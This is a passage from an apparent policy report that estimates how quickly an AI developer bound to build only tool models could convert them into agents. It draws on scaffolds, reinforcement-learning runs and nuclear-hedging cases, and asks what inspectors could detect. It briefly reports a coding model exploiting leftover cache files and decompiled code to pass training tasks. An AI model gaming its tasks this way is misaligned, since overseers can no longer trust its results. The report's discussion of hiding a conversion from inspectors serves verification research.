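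The paper's design includes a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the scaffold releases an answer and if it withholds it. The scaffold converts both probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. An increase in the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent raises the log-odds by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. This works best when withholding an answer is the cautious choice. An agent halfway through a job may do damage by stopping, and the paper notes that such an agent would need another cautious action to fall back on.

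The main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a predictor with a hidden agenda. It puts the probability of a dangerous predictor at no more than C × R. R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors with similar error, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a predictor would have to make many coordinated mistakes to cause the harm they have in mind, and C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. They concede that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

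Even if both numbers are as small as hoped, the theorem doesn't cover an owner who writes a goal into the scaffold. The paper acknowledges that the predictor could be part of an agentic system, but it leaves deliberate misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds out of scope, and lists safety cases for such scaffolds as future work.

This result is mixed for latency. A developer that built such a predictor would have taken great care to avoid making an agent by accident, but would also have an excellent component for building one on purpose, since an agent plans better with honest forecasts of what its actions would do. How well such an agent would work is unknown, because the paper gives requirements for much of the system, not a finished design.

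### How fast people have built scaffolds

OpenAI introduced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Sixteen days later, on 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video game company, released AutoGPT, a program that split a user's goal into smaller tasks and used GPT-4 to work through them. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* dates a first version, under another name, to 16 March, two days after GPT-4, but a meme encyclopedia is weak evidence for that date. In an interview quoted by DirectIndustry (2023), Richards said AutoGPT turned "what is essentially an advanced auto-complete, into an independent agent", and added that human supervision remained essential.

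AutoGPT did not work well. It often got stuck repeating the same task, partly because GPT-4 could take in only a limited amount of text and the program lost track of what it had done. It also relied on its own earlier output, so mistakes built up. If each step of a job succeeds 99 per cent of the time and nothing can repair a mistake, a 10-step job succeeds about 90 per cent of the time and a 200-step job about 13 per cent. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's own description, called the program an experiment and warned that the development version was often broken. Conversion time ends with the first *working* agent, so it is doubtful whether those 16 days should count.

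Later scaffolds are smaller and work much better. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford built an elaborate one, SWE-agent, in 2024, then built mini-SWE-agent to see whether something a hundred times simpler could do nearly as well. The mini-SWE-agent code repository dates from 28 June 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. The SWE-agent team says the agent is about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more code to connect it to a model and a computer. The model's only tool is the command line, which it can use to read and edit files and run programs.

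Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, read the program's code and noticed that it didn't depend on the special format many models use to request tools. It searched the model's reply for commands and ran them. This matters for a tool-only developer because its models may never have learned that format, but any model that helps programmers can write a command.

Orchard (2026), a software developer, planned to spend an afternoon building a small agent to understand a larger one. The core loop took about 50 lines of code. The project then grew over a weekend and into the following week, and most of that time evidently went into adding a web interface, lasting memory, helper agents and about 590 automated tests.

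The larger program was OpenClaw, an assistant that people control through messaging apps and that can reach their email, calendars and files. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025 under another name. Neurohive reports that he built the first prototype in under an hour. According to the blogger xergioalex, that version only passed messages between WhatsApp and Anthropic's Claude, with no tools and no memory, so the hour doesn't measure how long it took to turn the model into an agent. Steinberger built the agent later and wrote most of it with the help of OpenAI's coding agent, which a developer under a tool-only commitment wouldn't have.

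OpenClaw runs on Pi, a small coding agent by Mario Zechner. In *Pi*, Ronacher (2026) describes using the agent almost exclusively. When Pi lacks a feature, its users ask it to write one, and Ronacher had written none of his extensions by hand. A tool model couldn't install and test its own additions, but it could write the code for a person to paste in, so a tool-only developer would lose some convenience but probably little time.

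By early 2026 such scaffolds were widely available. Users of the code-sharing site GitHub bookmark projects they like by giving them stars. Willison reported that OpenClaw had more than 114,000 stars when it was two months old, and OpenClaw's website later listed more than 346,000, reached in under five months. Stars measure popularity and are weak evidence of how well a program works. A developer that planned to break its promise wouldn't need to have a scaffold ready, because it could download mini-SWE-agent or OpenClaw when it needed one.

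A week is therefore a generous estimate for building the scaffold. A company that already ran one for bounded jobs might need only an afternoon to permit more actions and set an open-ended goal. How well the resulting agent worked would depend on the model.

### How much the scaffold contributes

Mini-SWE-agent's developers tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Human reviewers had checked that each problem was clear and solvable and that its tests were sound. With Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic released in 2025, mini-SWE-agent solved 65 per cent. Anthropic had reported 70 per cent for the same model with its own unpublished scaffold. The comparison is rough because the results come from different teams, but it suggests that a good model loses little performance in a very plain scaffold.

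Weaker models seem to depend more on the details of the prompt. Educated Guesswork put Mistral Small, a model that can run on a personal computer, into a loop with a simulated thermometer and heater. The prompt asked it to check the living room and turn on the heat if the temperature was under 40 degrees. The thermometer always returned 25. The model turned on the heat when the prompt also told it to use the right tool for the heating, but without that phrase it read the temperature, replied that it couldn't control physical devices, and explained how a person might adjust a thermostat.

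In another run, the heater returned an empty message instead of confirming that it was on. The model then replied that it had no access to any tools, though it had just used both, and gave advice instead. The results varied from run to run, and the author blamed the model's small size. Still, this is roughly the failure one would expect from a tool model in an agent's loop.

Better scaffolding can make up for some of this. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent*, itayinbarr ran the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, in two scaffolds. One was Aider, a popular coding program, with its usual settings. The other was little-coder, which its designer had adapted to how small models behave. itayinbarr concludes that people had been too quick to assume that models of this size weren't worth testing as coding agents. A tool-only developer could likewise fit a scaffold to a model that hadn't been trained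 to act as an agent.

Nowaczyk goes further, arguing that reliability comes mainly from the architecture around a model. In his example, a system that diagnoses faults in electric vehicles, one part proposes a plan, another checks it against known hazards, a third tries it in a simulation, and a supervisor stops the work if a check fails. He thinks even an excellent model would behave inconsistently without such parts. The success of mini-SWE-agent counts against a strong version of this claim, at least for software, where a failed attempt does little harm and the model can try again. The claim is more convincing for vehicles. A developer in a hurry could also skip the parts that exist only to prevent harm, and build the rest in advance for jobs with a limited scope.

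### Models that had already learned to act

SWE-bench compares models by running each one inside mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score come from the models. The best published result rose from 65 per cent in the summer of 2025 to 68 per cent by September, and later passed 74 per cent with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The agent hardly changed over this period and remained about 100 lines long. SWE-bench cautions, however, that scores from the agent's first and second versions may not be comparable, because the second requests tools in the special format. Newer models have since overtaken all of these scores.

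Developers had trained the models in these tests to plan, use software and respond to what happened, largely through reinforcement learning. The tests therefore don't show that 100 lines of code would turn a tool model into a first-rate agent. Reid and colleagues call the software around a model "necessary but not sufficient" for a competent agent, and they attribute much of the skill of current agents to this kind of training.

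The history of SWE-agent supports them. In 2024, when companies mostly trained their models to chat, its developers put a lot of effort into special tools and interfaces to get useful work out of the models. A year later they found that much of this was unnecessary, because models had since been trained to do the difficult part themselves. Mini-SWE-agent is short because it relies on that training, which a tool-only commitment would presumably forbid.

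AutoGPT is closer to the case of a pure tool model, since GPT-4 was built mainly for conversation, but it probably underestimates how well a newer tool model would work as an agent. A tool model from late 2026 would know far more than GPT-4 did, write much better code and keep track of much longer texts. It might also have learned useful habits from permitted work, such as reading an error message and correcting a function. A tool-only developer's results would probably fall somewhere in the very wide range between AutoGPT's endless loops and the scores on SWE-bench.

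Software is also a favourable test case for agents because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a program can check code automatically and errors show up quickly, which helps both the agent and the people training it. Agents struggle more in law, where a qualified person has to judge the work, and in long-term planning, where early mistakes affect everything that follows. A scaffold might therefore work for fixing bugs on the first day but fail for months at running a business.

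A fairer test would run two versions of one recent model, identical except that only one was trained to act as an agent, in the first version of mini-SWE-agent, which needs no special format. Comparing their scores would show how much of an agent's ability the scaffold can draw out without that training. A company that sells agents could run this test now if it has kept a copy of the model from before the training.

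## Training for long tasks, and the total conversion time

In *OriGent*, Cui, Zhou and Zhuo (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that anyone can download, before and after training it as an agent. Both tests used the same 417 real bugs in chip designs and the code around them. Before training, the model took about 25 turns per bug, often stopped after its first edit or first failed build, and fixed 41 per cent of the bugs. After training, it took 222 turns on average and fixed 74 per cent. The scaffold was the same in both tests, so the improvement came from changes to the model's weights.

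This is close to the comparison a tool-only developer would want, although Qwen3.6 had probably already learned something about using software. A loop lets any model take 222 turns, but the model has to keep acting sensibly.

### How practice changes the weights

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can score. In one of the tasks that Cui and colleagues built, a circuit sends the message "HELLO, WORLD" over a USB cable. If it starts at the third character, it should send L first, but a fault makes it send H. The model gets a description of the fault and a sealed copy of the project. It reads files, edits the code, and runs a simulator until it ends the attempt. A program then tests whether the circuit now sends the L and whether a message sent from the beginning still works. The attempt scores 1 if it passes both tests and 0 otherwise.

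The model makes eight attempts at each task, and the training compares them. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its own score minus the average of the group:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_8) / 8

If three of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375, so each pass has an advantage of +0.625 and each failure −0.375. The training software then adjusts the weights to make every choice in the three passes slightly more likely and every choice in the five failures slightly less likely. Nobody labels which choices mattered, so training may also reinforce some bad choices in a successful attempt. But over thousands of attempts, useful habits such as running the simulator before finishing should appear more often in the passes, so training strengthens them.

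If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is a problem for a model that is new to long jobs. If it succeeded once in a hundred attempts, only about 8 per cent of its groups would contain at least one success (1 − 0.99⁸), and the computing spent on the other groups would be wasted. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people who work on building and using environments, and several said that a task should have a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent.

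Developers therefore often begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate recordings of successful work. Cui and colleagues used 8,447 recordings of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, completing other tasks of the same kind. Imitation produced most of the improvement, raising the score from 40.8 to 66.8 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.2.

In *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) describes how a model trained by imitation can make a small mistake that puts it in a situation none of the recordings covers, where it is likely to make another. Practice helps because the model makes its own mistakes and can learn from the attempts in which it recovered. Imitation also rarely takes a model far beyond its teacher. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers at the frontier, who have no better model to copy, may need reinforcement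 learning to make further progress. A tool-only developer would have no agent of its own to copy, but it might well have recordings of someone else's.

### What a stock of environments and recordings saves

Training environments are fairly cheap for a large company. Barber and Denain put the usual price of one task at $200 to $2,000, so the 2,163 tasks that Cui and colleagues used for reinforcement learning would cost about $430,000 to $4.3 million. A copy of a website for models to practise on costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

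It is harder to save time by spending more money. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main difficulty was making many tasks without lowering their quality, because a careless task rewards cheating. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a post about the coding model the software company released in May 2026, gives an example. The company had an agent delete features from working programs, then trained the model to rebuild them. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out part of what was missing. In another, it took apart compiled code to recover what it needed. A hedger could find many such loopholes in advance by testing its tasks on tool models, but some may appear only once a model is good enough at long tasks to exploit them.

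The more environments a developer has, the less credible it is that they are only for testing. One employee of an environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for testing by ten or twenty to one. A developer with a few hundred agent tasks could plausibly be testing, but one with twenty thousand would need to explain why testing required so many.

A tool-only developer might not need to own training tasks in advance, because others give them away. Cui and colleagues used AI agents to turn changes in 90 public projects into 18,257 tasks, and released 11,024 of them along with their recordings and training code. The developer could not run such agents itself without breaking its promise, but it could download the tasks they made.

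Recordings are available in even larger numbers. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* contains 67,074 recordings of agents working on real software problems. A collection from the cloud company Together AI has 258,000, of which 155,000 ended in success. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, an older and smaller open model, on that collection raised its score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.4 per cent. A developer could store all of this data on a few disks, but it would not produce an agent until somebody trained a model on it.

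### Training runs with published times

Most developers don't say how long their training took. Small teams did the runs below on modest numbers of chips, mainly Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip already several years old by 2026.

| Model | Starting model | Training | Chips and time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning on 4,500 tasks | 64 H100s for 6 days | 23% to 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified |
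| SERA | A 32-billion-parameter model | Imitation only | From 40 chip-days, including making the recordings | Up to 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified |
| OriGent | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, after imitation | Reinforcement learning on 2,163 tasks | 64 H100s for 15.4 days | 66.8% to 74.2% on 417 hardware bugs |

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a model that learned only from its own attempts, with no recordings to imitate. It scored 42.2 per cent on its first attempt, and 59 per cent on an easier test in which other software picked the best of 16 attempts. Fine-tuning the same starting model on Together AI's later collection of recordings gave a first-attempt score of 59.4 per cent. A developer short of time may therefore gain more from a good stock of recordings than from several days of practice.

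Shen and colleagues make the same case on cost, putting the price of beating earlier fully open agents at $2,000 and estimating that their method is 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning for equal results. Forty chip-days of work would take only 15 hours on 64 chips if it divided evenly. *SWE-Critix* (2026) reports that a different job, fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model to judge agents' work, also took about 15 hours, on 128 Huawei chips.

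The OriGent result shows that a small model can still be far behind the best after two weeks of training. On the same bugs, the leading models scored between 90 and 99 per cent in their own scaffolds. Even DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, whose work the small model had imitated, scored 92.6 per cent.

These times also leave out the attempts that failed. Together AI tried reinforcement learning on four models first trained to imitate Anthropic's Claude, and none improved after 100 rounds. Training on two other sets of tasks gave little improvement. The team also ran so many practice environments at once that the software managing them crashed. A developer that repeated the recipe today could avoid these mistakes but would probably make new ones, since its model and computers would be different.

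### Seventy-eight examples

For *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), four doctoral students used GPT-5 to complete 78 software and research jobs, retrying each one until it succeeded. The researchers then fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on recordings of the successful sessions, which raised its score on the AgencyBench test from 45.1 to 73.5 per cent. Training it instead on 10,000 examples from another collection raised the score to only 47.8 per cent, and training it on a set of 260 examples lowered the score to 29.2 per cent.

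A tool-only developer could record 78 jobs. It could even record people working without an AI agent, since employees already do long jobs on computers. However, Xiao and colleagues had an AI agent in every session, and it is not clear that purely human recordings would work as well.

The result is probably better evidence about GLM-4.5 than about how little training an agent needs. Its makers had already designed it for agent work, so the 78 examples may have drawn out skills it already had. AgencyBench also has only ten tasks. One is to build a game of Gomoku, or five-in-a-row, which is also the paper's example of a typical request, so the test may be rather close to the training material. The gains were smaller on two customer service tests, from 28 to 34 per cent and from 36.8 to 45.6 per cent. A model trained only to answer questions would presumably need more than 78 examples, although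 nobody seems to have tested this on a recent model.

### What the leading developers spend

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more extensive conversion. The team started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. They trained it further on a large body of code, then used reinforcement learning in the same scaffold their customers use. Its score on the company's own programming test rose from 36.0 to 61.3 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2, so an open model had caught up with some of the best agents of early 2026, at least in programming.

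This took far more computing than the small runs. Digital Applied reports that post-training an earlier model, Composer 1.5, used more computing than its base model's pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from its main body of data. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that a launch graphic for Composer 2.5 put Cursor's further training at about 85 per cent of the total computing. If the remaining 15 per cent was used to train the base model, Kimi K2.5, the conversion took nearly six times as much computing as that original training.

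DeepSWE is at the other extreme. Its 64 chips could have done at most 3.3 × 10²² operations in six days. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment. If Qwen3-32B read ten trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and turning it into an agent added less than 2 per cent to that total. The true figure is probably much lower, because chips never run at full speed.

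A DeepSWE-style conversion requires about as little further work as enriching uranium from 60 per cent to weapons-grade, but most of the work on Composer 2.5 came after its starting model was finished. A rule that permits powerful tool models therefore lets developers do nearly all the work of building a mediocre agent, but perhaps only a fraction of the work of building an excellent one.

A hedger could increase that fraction within the rules. Some of Cursor's further training was on code, which would make a tool model better at writing programs and which a tool-only commitment would presumably allow. Reinforcement learning can also use bounded tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or writing one function at a time, instead of training the model as an agent. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that reinforcement learning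 and other post-training produced 18 months of gains. Much of the early work taught models to reason about questions with checkable answers. A developer could do the same and leave only the training on long tasks until after its decision.

How much would remain is very uncertain. The research group Epoch AI discusses an estimate that raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. It finds the observation interesting but notes that it depends on a few points from charts without numbers on one axis. Better algorithms can also more than double the rate of improvement. A developer that broke its promise in 2028 would be using the algorithms of 2028, including some published by others.

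### From operations to days

If the amount of computing is known, the shortest possible training time follows from the number of chips:

time = operations / (chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the training uses. Suppose the training takes 10²⁴ operations, and the developer has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips together do 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, and the training takes 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. At 10 per cent, it takes 11.6 days.

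The longer time is more realistic for agents. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes chip utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. During an attempt, the model writes its reply one token at a time, which uses a chip inefficiently, and then waits for a program to run. In the OriGent run, generating and marking attempts took 85 per cent of the time, and updating the weights took 12 per cent.

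At 10 per cent utilisation, the formula gives these times:

| Operations | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 11.6 days | 1.2 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 116 days | 11.6 days | 1.2 days |
| 10²⁶ | 3.2 years | 116 days | 11.6 days |

The last column is plausible, since Cursor says it is training its next model with SpaceXAI on Colossus 2, a cluster equivalent to a million H100s.

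Training by imitation would take hours on such machines. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fine-tuning stage of up to 120 billion tokens, about three-quarters of which come from recordings of agents writing code. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on that many tokens would take about 2.3 × 10²² operations, which ten thousand chips at 25 per cent utilisation would finish in about two and a half hours.

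### Why more chips stop helping

The formula wrongly assumes that the work can be spread over any number of chips. The model has to finish each round of attempts before it can be trained on them, and the next round should use the improved model. Cui and colleagues needed 51 rounds, which took about 7.2 hours each. They allowed up to three hours for each attempt and up to one more hour to mark it. If the slowest attempt in every round took the full three hours, 51 rounds would take 153 hours, more than six days, even with unlimited chips.

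The minimum time grows with the length of the tasks. If an agent trains on tasks that take a full day, 51 rounds take 51 days. Faster chips would shorten the model's computing time, but not the time it spends waiting for a slow simulator.

Developers can work around these delays. For Composer 2, the Cursor Research Team updated the weights while attempts were still running, so they didn't have to wait for the slowest to finish. But parts of an attempt then come from an out-of-date version of the model, which can make training unstable. The team also copied unfinished attempts to storage so that a breakdown wouldn't waste the hours already spent. Developers could also train a model on short tasks first and hope that the skills carry over to long ones. This transfer needs testing, because *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents can fit their practice environments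 too closely.

### Adding up the steps

The table below gives this report's own estimate, based on the runs above. It assumes that the developer already has a strong tool model, scaffolds, environments, recordings and enough chips on the day it decides to convert, and that its staff have read the literature but have never done this conversion. The table counts the time only once where two steps overlap.

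| Step | What an open stock removes | Usable agent | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, and moving chips from other work | Buying and installing chips | 1 day | 1–7 days |
| Integration | Writing scaffolds, building tasks, collecting recordings | 1–3 days | 3–14 days |
| Training | Any part that the commitment allows | 1–15 days | 12–116 days |
| Final testing and repairs | Writing the tests | 1–3 days | 14–45 days |
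| First use inside the company | Arranging access to software and data | Under a day | Under a day |
| **Total** | | **About 4–22 days** | **About 1–6 months** |

The stock of tasks matters most for integration. Without it, the developer would have to commission thousands of tasks, check them for loopholes and connect them to its training software, which would probably take months. Even with the stock, the developer still has to make the parts work together, and small faults can disrupt training. The Cursor Research Team found that a fast but approximate way of doing division made training break down after roughly a hundred rounds, too late for the fault to show up on the first afternoon.

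A developer can save a good deal of time by overlapping the steps. On the first day it can put its tool model into a scaffold to make a rough agent, which can then help prepare the training. Cursor already uses earlier versions of Composer to set up practice environments for later ones. A developer can also test during training, as Cui and colleagues did when they scored 17 versions of their model in one run. Cursor also gives partly trained versions to customers and trains on what happens. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to a scaffold as faster and easier to undo than changes to a model's weights, but less lasting. A developer could use the scaffold to get an agent working at once, then replace the model inside it as better versions arrived.

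The total leaves out selling the agent or running thousands of copies of it, which belong to the time to decisive advantage.

### A usable agent and a frontier agent

A usable agent here is one that completes a fair share of jobs lasting about an hour, in a field where a program can check the results. If the tool model is already good enough, a scaffold alone would do, and the conversion takes between an afternoon and a week. Otherwise it takes about four days to three weeks. The lower end assumes imitation on a large cluster, and the upper end assumes a run like OriGent's.

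A frontier agent is one that can compete with agents sold by developers who never made such a promise. Training one is estimated to take 12 to 116 days. The low figure assumes 10²⁴ operations on 10,000 chips, and the high figure assumes 10²⁶ on 100,000. Composer 2.5 falls within this range on reasonable assumptions. If pretraining its base model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations, Cursor's further training took about 2.8 × 10²⁵, which would take 33 days on 100,000 chips at 10 per cent utilisation. A smaller company with 10,000 chips would need almost eleven months and so would miss the six-month limit.

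The range could be too long, because a developer with a million chips, or one that had already done most of its reinforcement learning on permitted tasks, might finish training in a week or two. The time for practice rounds and repairs would then matter more than the amount of computing. The range could also be too short, because frontier developers use most of their computing for experiments rather than the final run, according to a study by Epoch AI. Companies that follow others ought to need fewer experiments. Epoch AI checked this against the accounts of two Chinese developers and found that MiniMax fitted the idea but Z.ai didn't, so the evidence is inconclusive.

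Testing is the least certain entry in both columns. To be 95 per cent confident that its agent fails in fewer than one job in a hundred, a developer needs about 300 jobs in a row without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. For one in a thousand, it needs about 3,000. Copies of the agent can run these jobs in parallel, so 300 one-hour jobs might take an afternoon. But a job that lasts a month takes a month to test, and if the agent fails in the third week, the developer has to find the cause, train again and restart the test. Four repairs of a week each would use up most of the 45 days in the table.

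Unrehearsed conversions also tend to overrun. Japan's dockyards took almost four times as long as planned to convert *Taigei*, and the same overrun would stretch a three-week conversion to nearly three months. The effect would vary by developer, because the reliability needed depends on the use. An agent that fails in one job out of ten is too unreliable to sell to banks, but a company that breaks its promise in order to speed up its own research can tolerate that failure rate if its staff check the results. It could start using the agent while repairs continued.

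## What would still have to be concealed

An open hedger would have to conceal little about an agent's parts, but much more about what people do with them before and after the conversion.

### The parts, one by one

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments could look for breaches of a ban on certain AI research. Scher has in mind a halt to the development of superintelligence. Nobody seems to have published a similar study for a tool-only commitment, so the entries below are inferences from that paper and from how developers build agents.

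| Part | Could it be open? | Ordinary purpose | What an inspector would still need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool models | Yes | Answering questions, writing code | How well they already work in an agent's loop |
| Environments | Yes, though a huge stock would look odd | Testing | Whether anyone has trained a model in them |
| Scaffolds | Yes, for bounded jobs | Automating routine checks | Whether a person really approves each action |
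| Compute | Yes | Training and running tool models | What the chips are doing this week |
| Staff | Yes | Building tool models | Whether some have moved to work they can't discuss |
| Plans | Only vague ones | Preparing for a rival's breach | Whether a plan names people, chips and dates |
| Trial runs | Only if the rule permits them as safety tests | Finding out whether a tool model is dangerous | Who ran them and what they learned |
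| The decision | No, but a conditional threat could be | None | Whether anyone has taken it |
| Internal use | No | Resembles ordinary use of tool models | Whether people or the model choose the steps |

The main difficulty in monitoring compute is telling permitted training from forbidden training. Scher points out that if a treaty banned all new training, inspectors could try to distinguish training from running existing models, but that most realistic rules would be harder to enforce this way. A tool-only commitment is one of these harder rules because it allows developers to train models on bounded tasks. A model practising mathematics problems goes through the same cycle of attempts and weight updates as one practising 200-step repairs, so an inspector would have to see the tasks to tell which training was permitted.

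Scaffolds have a similar problem, even if the code waits for a person's approval at every step. If an employee clicks "yes" 400 times a day without reading the requests, the company has an agent in practice.

An inspector can at least check whether an ordinary purpose is genuine. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) describes one attempt, which concerned Iran's development of very fast detonators, a component that a nuclear weapon needs. Iran said it wanted them to prevent accidents with explosives and listed five such accidents, but the IAEA found that these didn't match the dates of the detonator work and were unrelated to it. Iran also said that its oil industry had wanted the detonators for deep boreholes from about 2007, and the IAEA accepted this as a plausible use. It concluded that the detonators had features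 relevant to a nuclear weapon, and acknowledged that their civilian uses were growing.

A developer that says it bought 5,000 agent tasks for testing should also have dated test results for most of them. If it has none, the inspector has reason to doubt the claim. A full set of results is only weak evidence for it, because a hedger would test its models too.

### Why a short secret is easier to keep

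A secret becomes more likely to leak as more people know it and as time passes. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving it away on any given day. The chance that the secret survives is then

(1 − 1/100,000)^(people × days)

If each person had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking the secret on any given day, independently of the others, a weapons programme employing 500 people for four years (730,000 person-days) would have less than a one in a thousand chance of staying secret. A conversion taking 50 people ten days (500 person-days) would have a 99.5 per cent chance. The leak rate is invented, and people don't leak independently, but the programme requires 1,460 times as many person-days of secrecy whatever the rate.

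An open hedger can also postpone its decision, so it has to hide its intention for less time. Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019), in *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, observe that most states firmly decide to build a weapon only when their experts are ready and they have, or nearly have, the material. Iran puzzled them because it seems to have decided in the late 1990s, when it had no working centrifuges, and then had to hide its intention for years. A developer that already had everything in place could start the day after it decided.

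Some hedgers make even their intention partly public. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022), a review of political scientist Vipin Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*, describes "insurance hedging", in which a state lets others know that it would build a weapon if some condition were met. Narang's example is Japan, which has told the United States that it would build one if it lacked a firm American security guarantee. A developer could similarly announce that it would convert if a rival did. Inspectors would then need to find out whether the developer believed that a rival had converted.

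### Who has needed to hide

In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) sorts states into those that hedge, sprint, hide, or pursue a weapon under the shelter of a greater power. In Shaw's account of the book, a hedger that decides to build a bomb sprints if it is too strong for others to stop. A weaker one takes shelter if a major power finds it useful enough to overlook the weapon, and otherwise it hides.

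Hiding a nuclear weapons programme has rarely worked. According to MIT News, Narang counts South Africa as the only state to have succeeded. Syria was within weeks of finishing a reactor when Israel bombed it. Narang argued in IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017) that hiding also makes a programme less efficient, which gives others more time to find it.

States have nevertheless preferred secrecy to open breakout. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, counts six countries that the IAEA had found in breach of their commitments: the five on Eisenstadt's list of failed sneak-outs, and Romania. All six had kept nuclear activities secret, and none had openly diverted material that inspectors were watching. Acton attributes this to the IAEA's skill at monitoring what a state declares. The agency is very good at this, he writes, and would probably notice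 if even a small amount of enriched uranium left a declared plant.

This explanation doesn't apply well to AI. A developer can run a different program on its own declared chips without moving anything off site. If inspectors can't detect the change quickly, the declared site becomes the better place to break a promise, and Acton's six cases are a poor guide to what a developer would do.

Narang's theory may be more useful here. His sprinters, such as the United States, the Soviet Union and China, could ignore objections because they were powerful. A much weaker AI developer could also ignore objections, and would not need to hide the conversion, if it finished before anyone could respond. This works best for a rough agent made in days. A frontier agent might take one to six months, and a developer that others could stop in that time would have the same reason to hide as Syria did.

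### Iran's open plants and secret designs

Iran has been both a hedger and a hider. Its enrichment program began in secret. An underground plant at Natanz became public in 2002, and Acton notes that Iran declared another, near Qom, only in 2009, when Western intelligence agencies were about to reveal it. Once declared, the plants became part of the permitted industry that later brought Iran within weeks of having enough material for a bomb.

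Arnold and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center studied part of an archive that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. According to the documents, Iran's leaders approved a programme called Project AMAD, with a budget and a plan to make five weapons and test one underground. By the time they halted it in late 2003, the design was complete and Iran was preparing the factories, but it had hardly any centrifuges running. The programme's leaders then divided the remaining research. They would openly do the work that had a plausible civilian purpose, such as measuring neutrons, and do the rest in secret. The Institute for Science and International Security, which also studied documents from the archive, describes the same division and says the open part was to be based at universities and research institutes.

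According to Arnold and colleagues, foreign intelligence agencies and the IAEA uncovered nearly all of Iran's work on producing bomb material, but much less of its work on the weapon itself. Iran had dug a tunnel complex at the Parchin military site, where it intended to cast and machine uranium parts. Israel and the United States knew that a tunnel existed but did not realise that it had anything to do with nuclear weapons. In 2015 the IAEA judged that Iran's weapon work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and some technical skills. Arnold and colleagues conclude that Iran had got much further.

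Arnold and colleagues saw only selected documents from the archive, could not authenticate them and had no Farsi speaker, though they found the level of detail convincing. Iran says the archive is a fake. The IAEA has since concluded that three sites in Iran belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s (Reuters, *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, 2025). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) still listed undeclared material and activities among the unresolved issues.

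If the archive is genuine, it is the best nuclear evidence that open latency makes concealment easier. Outsiders found the large industrial part of Iran's programme and missed much of the small part. Under a tool-only commitment, the large industrial part of making an agent is legal, so inspectors would be searching only for small things. Even with open latency, though, Iran had to hide its weapon work for years, and much of that work was testing.

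### Trials make the secret longer

*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) summarises the IAEA's finding that Iran carried out four explosive tests in 2003 with full-scale versions of the system that compresses a bomb's core. Iran also planned a "cold test", which uses a complete device with ordinary uranium in place of the weapons-grade core and is usually the last trial before a state builds a real weapon. The IAEA doesn't know whether the cold test took place. Its inspectors found particles of man-made uranium when they visited the test area in 2020, 17 years later.

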